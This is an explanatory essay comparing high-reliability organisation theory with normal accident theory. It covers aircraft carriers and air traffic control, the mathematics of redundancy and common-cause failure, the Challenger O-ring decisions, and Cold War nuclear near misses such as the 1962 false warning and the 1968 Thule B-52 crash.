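One senior officer asked the researchers to imagine San Francisco's airport with a single short runway that rocks from side to side. Planes take off and land at the same time, and crews refuel them with the engines running. Live bombs lie around, the deck is wet with salt water and oil, and the staff are twenty-year-olds, half of whom have never seen an aircraft up close.

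The ship has a steep formal hierarchy, and the researchers expected a constant series of orders and salutes. During flight operations they saw something closer to a discussion among colleagues. Officers from different units argued out the next day's flight plan, in person and by telephone, and asked a superior to decide only in the rare cases when they could not agree. Each officer resisted demands that would endanger his own unit while asking as much as he could of the others. Rochlin and colleagues think rank made this informality possible. Because everyone's position was settled, and all the officers suffered if the joint result was poor, they had little reason to hoard information or undermine one another.

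In quiet periods, decisions follow the hierarchy, but when work speeds up, authority moves to whoever has the relevant skill. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), an expert panel's report on American air traffic control, summarizes similar findings by La Porte and Paula Consolini. Under heavy traffic or in a crisis, controllers bypassed the formal structure, and coworkers recognized the person with the right skill as their leader for the task. The Berkeley researchers based their answer to Perrow's dilemma about control on observations like these.

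The junior sailor who can abort a landing also has a wider duty to suspend flight operations when he sees danger, because events on the deck can happen too fast for him to consult a superior. His superiors may review and criticize the decision, but they do not punish him for being wrong, and they often congratulate him in public if he was right. Without that protection, a nineteen-year-old who was only 80 per cent sure of a problem might well keep quiet.

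Air traffic controllers worked under a harsher rule. They had to keep aircraft at least five miles apart, or 1,000 feet vertically, and the FAA dismissed a controller who moderately breached the limit three times in a career. Such a rule encourages care, but it also gives people a reason to hide mistakes. The National Research Council's panel later urged the FAA's safety office to promote the idea that reporting an error is an achievement. So the organizations the group admired did not all reward people equally for admitting mistakes.

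The carriers' turnover surprised the researchers most. Almost the entire crew changed about every forty months, and half the officers left each year. Rochlin and colleagues credit this turnover with making the carriers more effective, although observers of the US Army had blamed turnover there for poor cohesion and frustrated soldiers. Because somebody was always new, nearly everyone was teaching as well as learning, and the ship became "one gigantic school". New officers questioned habits, and the chief petty officers, long-serving specialists who move between similar ships, had to defend them. People also carried lessons from one carrier to the next, often as "sea stories". The researchers concede that turnover brought confusion, and that some individual improvements disappeared before others could adopt them. They show convincingly that the Navy coped with turnover, but they had no carriers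 with stable crews for comparison, so they could not show that it helped.

Crew members also checked one another's work. As many as a dozen people around the ship might listen while teams set the landing engines, and staff in two places repeated the settings aloud. The radio traffic sounded incoherent to a visitor. Experienced listeners reacted almost instantly when something departed from the expected routine, even though they did not follow every word. Most officers also knew several other jobs and could take over in an emergency. This overlap is a form of redundancy, which Perrow doubted always makes a system safer.

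### The five principles

In 1999, Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld described collective mindfulness in terms of five principles. One, preoccupation with failure, means treating small lapses as possible signs of a larger problem and a long run of success as a reason for concern. Another, reluctance to simplify, means resisting the first convenient explanation, which the operators at Three Mile Island failed to do when they trusted the pressurizer level.

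Sensitivity to operations means paying attention to what is happening at the moment, as the carrier crew does when listening for a wrong setting. Commitment to resilience is the ability to contain errors and recover from them, on the assumption that some will always occur. The fifth, deference to expertise, means letting whoever knows most about a problem make the decisions, whatever their rank.

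The principles are easier to remember than the case studies, but harder to test. A researcher can count weeks of training or listeners on a radio channel. A reluctance to simplify is much harder to measure, and after an accident almost any organization will seem to have been too little preoccupied with failure. The principles also leave out much of what the Navy paid for, such as weeks of practice at sea and enough trained people to check one another's work, so a manager could endorse all five without spending anything.

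### Do highly reliable organizations exist?

There is good evidence that some organizations do dangerous work with very low failure rates. Their records count against Perrow's theory only if their systems are both interactively complex and tightly coupled, because the theory applies only to such systems.

Leveson and colleagues argue that most of the Berkeley systems were neither interactively complex nor tightly coupled. They consider air traffic control safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. Controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit what passes between them, reserve airspace for different kinds of flying, and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. La Porte himself calls the system less tightly coupled than railways, power grids or telephone networks, and Rochlin and colleagues say that controllers "deliberately stay far away from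 the edge".

Controllers can also slow the whole system down. After the government fired 11,400 striking controllers in 1981, a central FAA office that managed traffic flow nationwide became vital to coping with their absence. A nuclear plant that lost most of its operators would have fewer options.

This slack is fragile, though. High-flying jets cover six or seven miles a minute, so two flying head-on at the same height would close a five-mile gap in less than 25 seconds. Air traffic control is loosely coupled only as long as controllers maintain the gaps, and they are under pressure to fit in more traffic. La Porte describes efforts to "pack the system" until aircraft are just over the legal minimum distance apart. The organization therefore creates part of the slack, which supports the Berkeley view. But Perrow also recommends adding slack, so the success of air traffic control fits his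 theory too.

Rochlin and colleagues also describe work on aircraft carriers as tightly coupled, with severe time pressure. Leveson and colleagues reply that the researchers saw carriers in peacetime, when commanders could delay flights, divert aircraft or cancel flying in bad weather without major consequences. In wartime the ship has to launch aircraft when the wider operation requires it. Rochlin and colleagues accept that the balance between safety and effectiveness shifts in war. Their observations therefore do not establish that carrier crews would keep the same safety record in combat.

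Perrow's chart lists power grids as tightly coupled but mainly linear, so a well-run grid does not contradict him either. Diablo Canyon is the only Berkeley case he would clearly classify as both complex and tightly coupled. But a clean record at a single plant proves little, because both Perrow and the Berkeley researchers would expect it.

### Did the practices produce the record?

The Berkeley group chose organizations because they seemed reliable, which makes it hard to tell why they were. Suppose nine in ten organizations with clean records retrain their staff constantly. If nine in ten of those that had disasters did so too, there is no sign that retraining helped. If only three in ten did, retraining probably helped, or at least accompanied something else that did. A researcher who visits only the successful organizations has to guess how common retraining was among those that had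 disasters.

Rochlin's criteria suggest a way around the problem. Because they concern the demands on an organization, someone could list every organization that meets them and compare the practices of those with good and bad records. Most research in the field has not done this, as Roberts concedes.

The carrier studies include some comparisons that the researchers did not plan as experiments. One carrier had two weeks cut from its training period to save money and had to finish training during a demanding mid-ocean exercise. The crew succeeded, but with visibly higher risks to people and equipment. A newly built carrier had the Navy's ranks, rules and manuals from the start, yet its first crew could not arrange aircraft effectively on the deck. The designers had turned the control room's model of the deck at right angles to the real one, and the model partly blocked the officer's view from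 his only window. Both cases suggest that a formal structure cannot replace practice at sea.

The *Enterprise*, the ship with the clean landing record, also ran aground on Bishop Rock off San Diego. Rochlin and colleagues suspect that this was partly due to a difficult exercise that combined parts of two usually separate ones. Roberts observed that the ship's navigation bridge worked under more formal and traditional rules than the flight deck, and thought that it too would benefit from letting junior sailors call a halt. As the Berkeley explanation predicts, the accident happened where the crew made less use of a practice the researchers admired. But it was a single accident, and the bridge and the flight deck differ in many other ways.

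Bourrier compared four nuclear plants more systematically, one of them Diablo Canyon. Staff often departed informally from the rules at some plants and seldom at others, and she traced the difference to how each plant had organized its work. Her study supports the Berkeley view that organization affects behaviour, but connecting that behaviour to accidents would require data from many more plants or many more years.

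The good records may also have other explanations. Leveson and colleagues quote La Porte and Consolini's 1991 statement that people in these organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". If so, they argue, ordinary safety engineering could make the work safe without any special culture. A system whose interactions people understand that well is also not very complex by Perrow's definition.

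Carriers fit this objection less neatly than air traffic control does. Rochlin and colleagues found that probably no one in the Navy knew all the tasks on a carrier or how they depended on one another. The *Carl Vinson* had tried to install a computer system, ZOG, that needed nearly complete knowledge of the ship's operations, but that knowledge was almost impossible to collect. The crew understood the equipment well, but what they knew about coordinating the work was spread among thousands of people and mostly unwritten. This may be why the researchers found constant conversation so important.

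### Can other organizations copy them?

Leveson and colleagues think the practices may not transfer to other organizations, because the ones the Berkeley group studied had unusual advantages. The 1987 article and La Porte's history support much of this. The table lists conditions that seem to have helped and how they applied in the two cases the group described most fully.

| Condition | Aircraft carriers in peacetime | Air traffic control |
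|---|---|---|
| Thorough technical knowledge | Chief petty officers with long service teach newcomers | Long training and careful selection |
| Time to learn from experience | Many weeks of practice before each deployment | New equipment arrives over decades |
| Money for safety | The Navy pays for time at sea | Until 1980, Congress never cut the sum requested |
| Outsiders who notice problems | Referees assess the ship's training | Members of Congress fly regularly |
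| A safe way to stop | Sailors can halt landings | The FAA can hold aircraft on the ground |
| Priority for safety | Flights can usually wait | Keeping aircraft apart is the controllers' first duty |

Congress supported the service because its members often fly between Washington and their home districts and so depend on it personally. La Porte traces their interest to a highly publicized crash that killed Senator Bronson Cutting in 1935. This source of support is unusual, since people who live beside a chemical plant seldom have that kind of influence over its budget.

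Leveson and colleagues overstate some of the advantages when they write that air traffic control has stayed essentially the same for thirty years and that carriers have changed little in nearly 75. La Porte describes controllers adapting to radar, jets and computers, and Rochlin and colleagues describe how jets and the angled flight deck forced crews to relearn their procedures. Still, these changes came slowly enough for people to learn from each one before the next arrived. In 1997, the National Research Council's panel asked whether controllers would keep their ability to improvise as they came to depend on more advanced technology. It suggested studying how leadership worked informally at the control facilities before reorganizing them.

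Leveson and colleagues also claim that carriers in peacetime have no goals that conflict with safety, because their main purpose is to launch and land aircraft safely. Yet Rochlin and colleagues describe a constant conflict. A carrier with fewer aircraft on deck would be safer but a weaker warship, so the Navy accepts the crowding. Air traffic controllers face a similar conflict, since airlines want to avoid delays and unnecessary costs. Still, an organization can put safety first more easily when providing safety is much of its purpose. Leveson and colleagues contrast this with NASA, which gave employees of the Space Shuttle programme a screensaver that counted down the seconds to the deadline for completing the International Space Station.

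Organizations may also go through deadly accidents on the way to high reliability. Those the group studied had learned a good deal by trial and error in the past, although organizations of this kind are supposed to be unable to learn that way. In 1956 two airliners left their normal routes to show their passengers the Grand Canyon and collided, killing 128 people. The government responded with a new control service for high-flying aircraft, and after three more accidents in 1958 it tightened the rules again. Rochlin and colleagues call the Navy's written guidelines a "book of historical errors".

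They expected the Soviet Union, which was then fitting out a large carrier, to go through a similar process. They thought its navy would need several training cycles of two or three years each even to approach Western performance, and that some sailors would probably die along the way. They doubted that it would match American operations that century, because it had a more rigid structure and gave its sailors less training on the job. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, before the prediction could be fairly tested. But the prediction shows that the researchers did not think others could copy the Navy simply by buying the same ships or reading about its methods.

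The Berkeley group's best reply to critics who say it promised too much is therefore that it described rare and expensive conditions and did not prescribe how to create them. La Porte was willing to discuss the findings with any manager or regulator who asked, but he did not think it was an academic's job to design particular organizations. The group did give some advice, however. In 1987 it told the Navy that if budgets shrank, training and evaluation would have to change to reduce the stress on crews. It also hoped from the beginning to find principles for designing better systems.

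### How the term spread

According to Bourrier, the label grew more popular each year, until some research that used it had little to do with the founders' aims. The group had offered its list of characteristics as a starting point, but others came to treat it as a set of minimum conditions for success, and one author presented it as a four-step model of quality management. Companies concerned about their safety or public image wanted to become HROs and, perhaps more importantly, to be known as HROs. Hospitals joined them after a 1999 American report on deaths from medical errors.

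To Bourrier, scholars and experts also seem to have forgotten society's part in the original definition as the label spread. A company can call itself highly reliable, but it cannot by itself create a public that refuses to tolerate its failures or a legislature that will pay to prevent them.

Roberts finds it disconcerting that the term has become a marketing label. She quotes Weick's objection that a catchword makes thinking seem unnecessary, as if an organization that earned the title could "move on to other things". Moving on would be dangerous by the group's own account, because the people it studied feared becoming complacent.

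## Redundancy: when backups make a system safer and when they do not

The Berkeley researchers thought a main reason carrier crews were reliable was that they checked one another's work. According to Leveson and colleagues, Roberts found that high-reliability organizations duplicate both equipment, such as computers, and people, such as those who perform a safety check. Perrow and Sagan replied that backups often fail along with whatever they back up, make the system harder to understand and encourage people to take risks. Unlike most disagreements between the two camps, this one has a fairly clear answer, at least for machines. How much a backup helps depends on whether the parts fail for separate reasons or for the same one.

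### Why engineers trust backups

In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann was working out how to build a dependable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same information to several identical machines and accepting the answer most of them gave (Downer 2009, *When Failure is an Option*). A system built this way could be more reliable than any of its parts.

Suppose a pump fails on 1 per cent of the occasions when a plant needs it. If a second pump fails equally often, but for unrelated reasons, both will fail on 0.01 × 0.01 of those occasions, or 0.01 per cent. With a third such pump, all three will fail on one occasion in a million.

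Multiplying failure rates also lets engineers claim levels of reliability that they could never test. The FAA requires each safety-critical element of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours. One test rig would take about 114,000 years to run for a billion hours. But if two independent parts each fail once in 32,000 hours, they will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. A rig can run for 32,000 hours in under four years.

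### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

These calculations are valid only if the failure of one part doesn't make the failure of another more likely. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines, although it could have flown relatively safely on one. The industry had thought losing all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. The engines restarted once the plane dropped out of the ash cloud. On a Lockheed L-1011, the same maintenance staff refitted the oil lines on all three engines and left out the rings that prevent leaks. At Three Mile Island, maintenance staff had closed the valves on both emergency feedwater lines.

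Engineers often allow for shared causes with the beta-factor model. It divides a unit's probability of failure, *p*, into two parts. A fraction β of its failures come from causes that disable all the units at once, and the rest come from causes that affect that unit alone. A set of *n* units fails if a shared cause strikes or if every unit fails separately, so the probability that the whole set fails is approximately

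β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]^*n*

The formula is approximate because it double-counts the tiny chance that a shared cause occurs and both pumps also fail on their own. Suppose that *p* is 1 per cent and that a tenth of failures have a shared cause. Shared causes then disable both pumps 0.1 per cent of the time. Each pump also has a 0.9 per cent chance of failing on its own, so the chance that both do is 0.0081 per cent. The pair therefore fails about 0.108 per cent of the time, roughly eleven times as often as two fully independent pumps would.

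| Number of pumps | Chance that all fail, with no shared causes | With 1% of failures shared | With 10% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.020% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.010% | 0.100% |

A third pump barely helps in the last column because no number of backups can bring the total below β*p*. Better parts don't solve the problem either. If each pump fails once in 10,000 attempts, two independent pumps will fail together once in 100 million. If a tenth of their failures have a shared cause, they will fail together about once in 100,000, a thousand times as often. Ignoring shared causes therefore underestimates the risk of joint failure by the largest factor when the parts are very reliable.

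The model assumes that the units are equally reliable and that a shared cause always disables all of them, so it underestimates the benefit of a third pump if some causes would disable only two. It also assumes that adding a unit creates no new dangers.

Estimating β is the main difficulty. Engineers could test two units together and count how often both fail, but Downer points out that this would take as long as the tests the multiplication was meant to avoid, so they have to rely on experience with similar equipment or on judgement.

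Designers can try to reduce β by making backups different. Separate teams may write software in different programming languages, and US Navy navigators compare satellite data with bearings on landmarks. But if two teams both design engines to survive birds of up to four pounds, a 20-pound swan could wreck either engine. According to Downer, experiments suggest that differing designs are safer than identical copies, but less safe than independent units would be.

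### Sagan's three ways for a backup to backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that extra guards might make the sites less secure and described three ways this could happen.

An added component may cause a failure that disables the whole system, which Sagan called a common-mode error. An extra security guard, for example, might be working for terrorists. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe a case from the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

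Aircraft engines illustrate the trade-off between this danger and the benefit of a backup. Perrow wrote in 1984 that two engines are better than one and "four better than two", but Downer's invented example shows that four can be worse. His aircraft can fly on a single engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. With one engine, the plane would crash on 10 per cent of flights. With two it would crash on 2.8 per cent, with three on 3.0 per cent and with four on 3.9 per cent. The second engine makes the plane much safer, but each one after that adds more crashes from explosions than it prevents from loss of power. Boeing used similar reasoning, with very different probabilities, to argue that its 777 was safer with two engines.

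In social shirking, Sagan's second mechanism, people who share a task make less effort because each expects the others to do it. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examined the figures Sagan used to illustrate it. In that example, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If an attack succeeds only when every guard fails, two guards are 84 per cent effective, four are 76 per cent effective and six are 0 per cent effective.

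Bunn showed that the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the force reaches about 92 per cent with five guards and then declines slowly. If the multiplier is 0.95, it approaches 100 per cent. Additional guards could even make the others more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and having more colleagues might make them more willing to fight. Bunn found no public data for determining which curve is right, and suggested collecting some during the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage to test their security.

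Overcompensation, the third mechanism, means that people take more risks because they feel protected. The extra risk-taking needed to cancel a backup's benefit depends on β, the share of failures that have a shared cause. An independent second pump cuts failures a hundredfold, so operators would have to rely on the pumps in dangerous situations a hundred times as often to cancel the benefit. If a tenth of failures have a shared cause, relying on them about nine times as often would be enough.

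Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a growing guard force and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Common-mode errors made security worse, and shirking wasted effort and aggravated the damage. Overcompensation did not make the system backfire, but left it more vulnerable to common-mode errors. The simulation shows the consequences of Sagan's hypotheses but does not test whether they are true. In an earlier version of the paper, Ghaffarzadegan assumed that supervisory capacity stayed fixed as the number of guards grew, which makes infiltration easier. Managers could avoid some of that effect by also hiring more supervisors.

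### The *Challenger*'s backup seal

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. Each booster consisted of stacked steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. The Titan III, the Air Force rocket on which the booster's design was based, had only one O-ring in each joint. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, added a second seal as a backup. It originally planned to use two different kinds of seal because they would respond differently during assembly, but later switched to two of the same kind, partly because they made assembly easier.

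The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the joint had to be longer than the Titan's to fit a backup ring, and that the longer joint bent more under pressure. Thiokol had expected the pressure at ignition to close the joint, but a 1977 test showed that the pressure opened it. By 1979 engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center were warning that the backup ring could lose contact with the metal. The bending that strained the primary ring could therefore also disable its backup.

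Technicians could also check for leaks by pumping gas into the space between the rings. But the gas blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from the heat of the rocket, and jets of flame came through the holes and burned the rings. In the joints at the nozzle, signs of damage appeared on 12 per cent of flights when the test pressure was 50 pounds per square inch, 56 per cent at 100 pounds and 88 per cent at 200 pounds. The percentages come from only a handful of flights each, but Thiokol and NASA witnesses agreed that they had known about the effect. They kept the higher pressure because at lower pressures the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing.

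In 1980 NASA classified the shuttle's booster joint as one whose failure could destroy the shuttle but which had a backup. The classification document included the caveat that the backup could not be verified once the pressure passed 40 per cent of its expected maximum. In December 1982 NASA changed the classification to show that the joint had no reliable backup, but managers still believed it had one unless the parts fitted unusually badly. They also waived the rule that required a backup. In January 1985, on the coldest launch up to that time, the rings were at 53°F (12°C) and hot gas got past a primary ring. A review the next month nevertheless accepted the damage because of "limited exposure time and redundancy".

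The backup did work at least once. In April 1985 the primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed, but the secondary ring held despite being burned and probably saved the flight.

Cold weakened both rings. In Thiokol's tests, a ring at 100°F (38°C) stayed in contact with metal plates as they moved apart. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F (10°C) it had not regained contact after ten minutes. On the night before the *Challenger* launch, with freezing weather forecast, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned NASA that the cold would make the primary ring seal more slowly. By the time gas reached the secondary ring, the joint might have opened too far for that ring to seal. Thiokol recommended a delay, but its managers reversed the recommendation after NASA officials objected. The joint was at about 31°F (−1°C) at launch.

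Leveson and colleagues argue that having a backup made the decision makers overconfident. The evidence for this is stronger for the years before the Challenger launch than for the night before it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, told the Presidential Commission that he had argued that night from the official case for flying with a single working seal. He was confident that the primary ring would hold. In the earlier years, NASA had kept flying instead of redesigning the joint partly because it believed in the backup.

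### Random failures and design errors

Leveson and colleagues think Perrow and the Berkeley researchers were discussing different kinds of failure. Redundancy protects against random failures of individual components, such as a worn bearing or one sailor's slip in setting an arresting engine, because a second bearing or sailor is unlikely to fail in the same way at the same moment. Most of the Berkeley examples are failures of this kind in loosely coupled systems. Perrow was mainly concerned with design errors in complex, tightly coupled systems, where an identical backup contains the same error. When a number too large for the software shut down the guidance computer on the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the identical backup had already failed for the same reason.

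In the formula, β is close to zero for purely random failures and close to one for errors that every copy shares, so both camps can be right about their own examples. For machines, this settles most of the argument, because whether redundancy works depends on what the units have in common.

The distinction is less clear-cut than Leveson and colleagues suggest. Backups with different designs give some protection against design errors. It is also not always obvious in advance which kind of failure to expect. Engineers at Marshall and Thiokol disagreed for years about how far the joint opened, and NASA was still waiting for an independent test to settle the matter when *Challenger* flew.

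Civil aviation copes better than most industries. Downer attributes this to regulators having extensive records from earlier aircraft and requiring new designs to resemble them closely, rather than to calculations about backups. In industries with less experience or faster innovation, regulators have to rely more on the calculations, although they have less evidence that the backups are independent.

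### People as backups

Much less is settled about people, because their reliability can change when someone else is checking. Suppose one careful inspector misses 10 per cent of faults. Two equally careful inspectors working independently would together miss 1 per cent. If each relaxes and misses 20 per cent, together they miss 4 per cent, which is still better than one careful inspector. The pair does worse only if each misses more than about 32 per cent. Moderate shirking therefore doesn't cancel the benefit of a second inspector, provided the two are independent.

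It is difficult to make people independent backups for one another, because they share training, habits and distractions. In 1972 the crew of an Eastern Airlines jet near Miami was so absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light that nobody noticed the autopilot had disengaged, and the crash killed 101 people. At Three Mile Island, the person who suspected that a valve was open had just arrived. For twin-engine flights over wide oceans, airlines try to preserve some independence by having different people do the same maintenance job on each engine.

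Unlike a duplicate machine, people can also notice that the design itself is wrong. The crew of Apollo 13 made repairs that nobody had planned. But monitoring a stable system for rare faults is boring and gives people little practice at dealing with them. A co-pilot who is afraid to contradict the captain is also a poor backup. The carriers' practice of praising junior sailors who call a halt may therefore matter as much as the number of people listening, although the Berkeley studies did not measure either effect.

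### Removing the hazard instead

Dulac and colleagues argue that Perrow was too pessimistic because redundancy was the only engineering remedy he considered. Designers can also substitute safer materials, simplify connections, and separate parts so that a failure in one cannot spread to another. Aircraft makers, for example, put engines in casings that can contain broken fan blades, and run passenger entertainment and flight controls on separate computers. Other measures, such as lifeboats, limit the harm if an accident happens.

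Some of the remedies that Dulac and colleagues recommend add parts that can themselves fail, such as monitors and interlocks. An example of an interlock is the switch that stops a microwave oven when someone opens the door. Perrow's objection still applies to these parts, though less strongly if they are simple. Leveson and colleagues acknowledge that simple, loosely coupled designs are often less efficient, so a company may have to give up some performance or money to use them.

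The Titan's joint was a simpler alternative to a second O-ring. Its insulation fitted so tightly that the ring did not have to withstand the full force of the burning gas. The chief engineer of another booster contractor reported in 1984 that Titans had flown more than a thousand pressure joints without a failure. In August 1985 Thiokol told NASA headquarters that a tighter joint without putty, perhaps with an added baffle, could stop the rings from burning. In the same briefing it advised that the existing design was safe to fly as long as every joint passed the high-pressure leak check.

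## Near misses and the test on American nuclear weapons

NASA's managers saw shuttle flights that returned with burned seals as a reason to keep flying, but they could equally have seen them as narrow escapes. Sagan faced a similar ambiguity in *The Limits of Safety*. There was no accidental nuclear explosion on record, so he could not compare the two theories by counting disasters. He worked out where their predictions differed and checked those predictions against records of near misses.

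### What each theory predicted

Sagan had to turn the Berkeley group's descriptions of particular organizations into general claims. In a passage quoted in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations*, he wrote that the group shared the assumption that well-run organizations "can compensate for well-known human frailties", which he found more plausible than a "naive belief" in human rationality. He then listed the conditions the group associated with safety and contrasted each with what a follower of Perrow would expect.

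| Subject | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' priorities | Leaders put safety first and make this clear to everyone | Safety competes with output, careers and the interests of each unit |
| Redundancy | Overlapping checks and backups make the whole more reliable than its parts | Backups hide shared causes of failure and make the system harder to understand |
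| Decentralization | People close to a problem have the authority to act, and a strong common culture guides them | Tight coupling requires central control at the same time, and a strong culture can encourage cover-ups |
| Training | Constant operation, drills and simulations prepare staff for surprises | Staff cannot rehearse an emergency that nobody has imagined |
| Learning | Organizations correct themselves after accidents and near misses | Blame and faulty reporting leave the causes in place |

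Sagan's pessimistic column goes further than Perrow's 1984 book, which dealt mainly with the structure of technical systems. Perrow credits Sagan with bringing out two features of organizations that the theory had neglected. The first is bounded rationality, an idea from the social scientist Herbert Simon. Organizations have a limited ability to calculate and coordinate, so they rely on routines and often accept the first option that seems good enough. The second is the pursuit of group interests, as when a department protects its budget or independence at the expense of safety.

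### Why nuclear command looked like favourable ground

Sagan tested the pessimistic view on a case where it seemed least likely to hold. Campbell Craig's *Testing Organisation Man*, an article on Sagan's book, gives the reasons. Political leaders wanted above all to avoid an accidental nuclear war, and senior officers would have suffered in one like everyone else. The armed forces trained their members intensively, demanded obedience and kept them apart from civilian life. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and long-range missiles, also had ample money. Its B-52 bombers flew some 20 million miles on alert around the time of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis without a reported accident.

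Sagan returned to the subject in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (2003), a book-length debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz. He called the United States a "tough test" of his approach because its military is highly professional and under strong civilian control. If even the United States had serious safety problems, he expected other countries to have worse ones.

Nuclear command also met Perrow's two conditions. The system of weapons, radars and communications was very complex, and it was tightly coupled by design because commanders wanted to be able to retaliate before an attack destroyed their forces. Early in the Cold War, when bombers carried the weapons, each side would have had many hours to check whether a warning was real. Intercontinental missiles cut that time to about thirty minutes in the 1960s, and missile submarines off the coasts cut it to less than ten in the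 1970s.

Conditions in nuclear command were less favourable to high reliability in other ways. A carrier's crew learns by landing aircraft thousands of times while referees and inspectors watch. SAC could practise flying bombers, but nobody could practise a real nuclear confrontation, and secrecy kept most outsiders from seeing what went wrong. A defender of the Berkeley view could therefore say that nuclear command lacked some of the conditions that had helped the carriers. The test still has some value, but a poor result for SAC damages the Berkeley view less than Sagan's reasoning suggests.

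### The false warning of 28 October 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and demanded their removal. In *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, Bernstein (2012) writes that the United States then had about 27,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 3,000. On the morning of 28 October, NORAD, the command responsible for North American air defence, received a report that a nuclear missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida.

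A radar operator had inserted a test tape that simulated an attack from Cuba, and officers in the control room mistook it for a real one. According to Craig, the radar had also picked up a satellite near Cuba at about the same moment. Either event alone would probably have caused little trouble, but together they looked like a confirmed attack. This is the kind of interaction Perrow described, and part of the false evidence came from a procedure for testing the warning system.

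The officers discovered the mistake only when the expected explosion did not happen. Nobody had launched anything in the meantime, but it is hard to know how much credit the organization deserves for that. Its officers may have been sensibly reluctant to act on a single report of one missile, since a country with thousands of weapons would be unlikely to start a nuclear war by firing just one. They may also have had too little time to do anything but wait. Sagan found that the military did not change the relevant procedures afterwards.

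### Missiles in California and Montana

Two other incidents during the crisis involved American missiles. At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, SAC kept ten intercontinental missiles for tests. When the crisis began, it secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of them. It then launched the tenth over the Pacific in a scheduled test. Nobody had considered that Soviet intelligence might learn about the warheads and mistake the launch for the start of an attack.

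No barrier stopped this missile test. The missile flew as planned, and the danger depended on what Soviet observers saw and how they interpreted it. Unlike the false warning, the incident was not caused by broken equipment or a slip. One part of the organization followed its test schedule while another prepared for war, and both did what their instructions required. This is bounded rationality as Simon described it.

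Officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana seriously violated safety rules by rigging their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them immediately and on their own. Presumably they worried that they would be unable to fire quickly enough if war came. No launch followed, but while the arrangement lasted, the main protection against an unauthorized attack was the officers' restraint.

The Malmstrom case shows a limit to the Berkeley argument for giving authority to people on the spot. Sailors who may halt a carrier landing cannot order one, but the officers at Malmstrom had given themselves the power to launch missiles they could not recall.

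### The bomber over Thule

In the late 1950s the United States began building a chain of radars to detect Soviet missiles, including one at Thule in Greenland. SAC planned to launch its vulnerable bombers as soon as a warning arrived. But if the radar's communications went dead, commanders would not know whether a cable had failed or a Soviet attack had destroyed the station. NORAD therefore installed sensors at Thule that would report a nuclear explosion by radio. SAC added a B-52 that circled above the base continuously so its crew could see whether it had been attacked.

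The bombers on this mission also belonged to the force that stayed in the air ready for war, so they carried thermonuclear weapons. According to Sagan, nobody in the Pentagon or at SAC headquarters imagined that the plane might crash and one of its bombs explode. Such an explosion could have cut off contact with both the radar station and the bomber and set off the sensors, so that all three sources of information pointed to a Soviet attack. The mission, added as an extra channel to clarify an ambiguous signal, could therefore have produced a convincing false one.

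On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out in the cabin of a B-52 on the Thule mission. The crew bailed out, and one of the seven men died. The plane crashed on the sea ice several miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

The strongest defence in this case was the bombs' design. Engineers had built them so that an accidental explosion of the conventional charge would not set off a nuclear one, and this protection did not depend on where the plane came down or who was on duty. The crash's distance from the base was more a matter of luck. A crash on the station would have cut off contact with the radar and the bomber at the same time, even without a nuclear explosion.

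Civilian officials cancelled the airborne alert programme in 1968, after a series of B-52 crashes. The government had learned that routine flights with nuclear weapons were too dangerous, but SAC still planned to fly armed B-52s above the Thule radar in future crises, even though such flights had created the particular danger there.

### How blame and rivalry get in the way of learning

Sagan thinks the same few incentives explain much of this. After an accident, senior people benefit from finding that a junior operator was at fault, because this protects them and because dismissing an operator is usually easier than changing a procedure. Junior staff know this, so they have good reason not to report a mistake that nobody else has noticed. Their superiors then see fewer warnings and may conclude that the system is working well.

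Secrecy makes this worse, because people outside the organization cannot check its account of events. The military investigated the Malmstrom incident after the crisis, but somebody altered the evidence to hide from higher authorities that the officers could have launched missiles without permission. Sagan argues that a close-knit culture can make people worry too much about their organization's reputation and dismiss critics inside and outside it. The Berkeley researchers admired such cohesion on aircraft carriers, where it helped people to speak up, but it may have led people at Malmstrom to keep quiet.

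Units within an organization also compete. NORAD already had sensors at Thule, but SAC wanted its own bomber overhead, partly to control the means of warning itself. Sagan adds that organizations sometimes install backups after an accident mainly to appear to be doing something, or to bring a unit more staff and money, rather than to improve safety.

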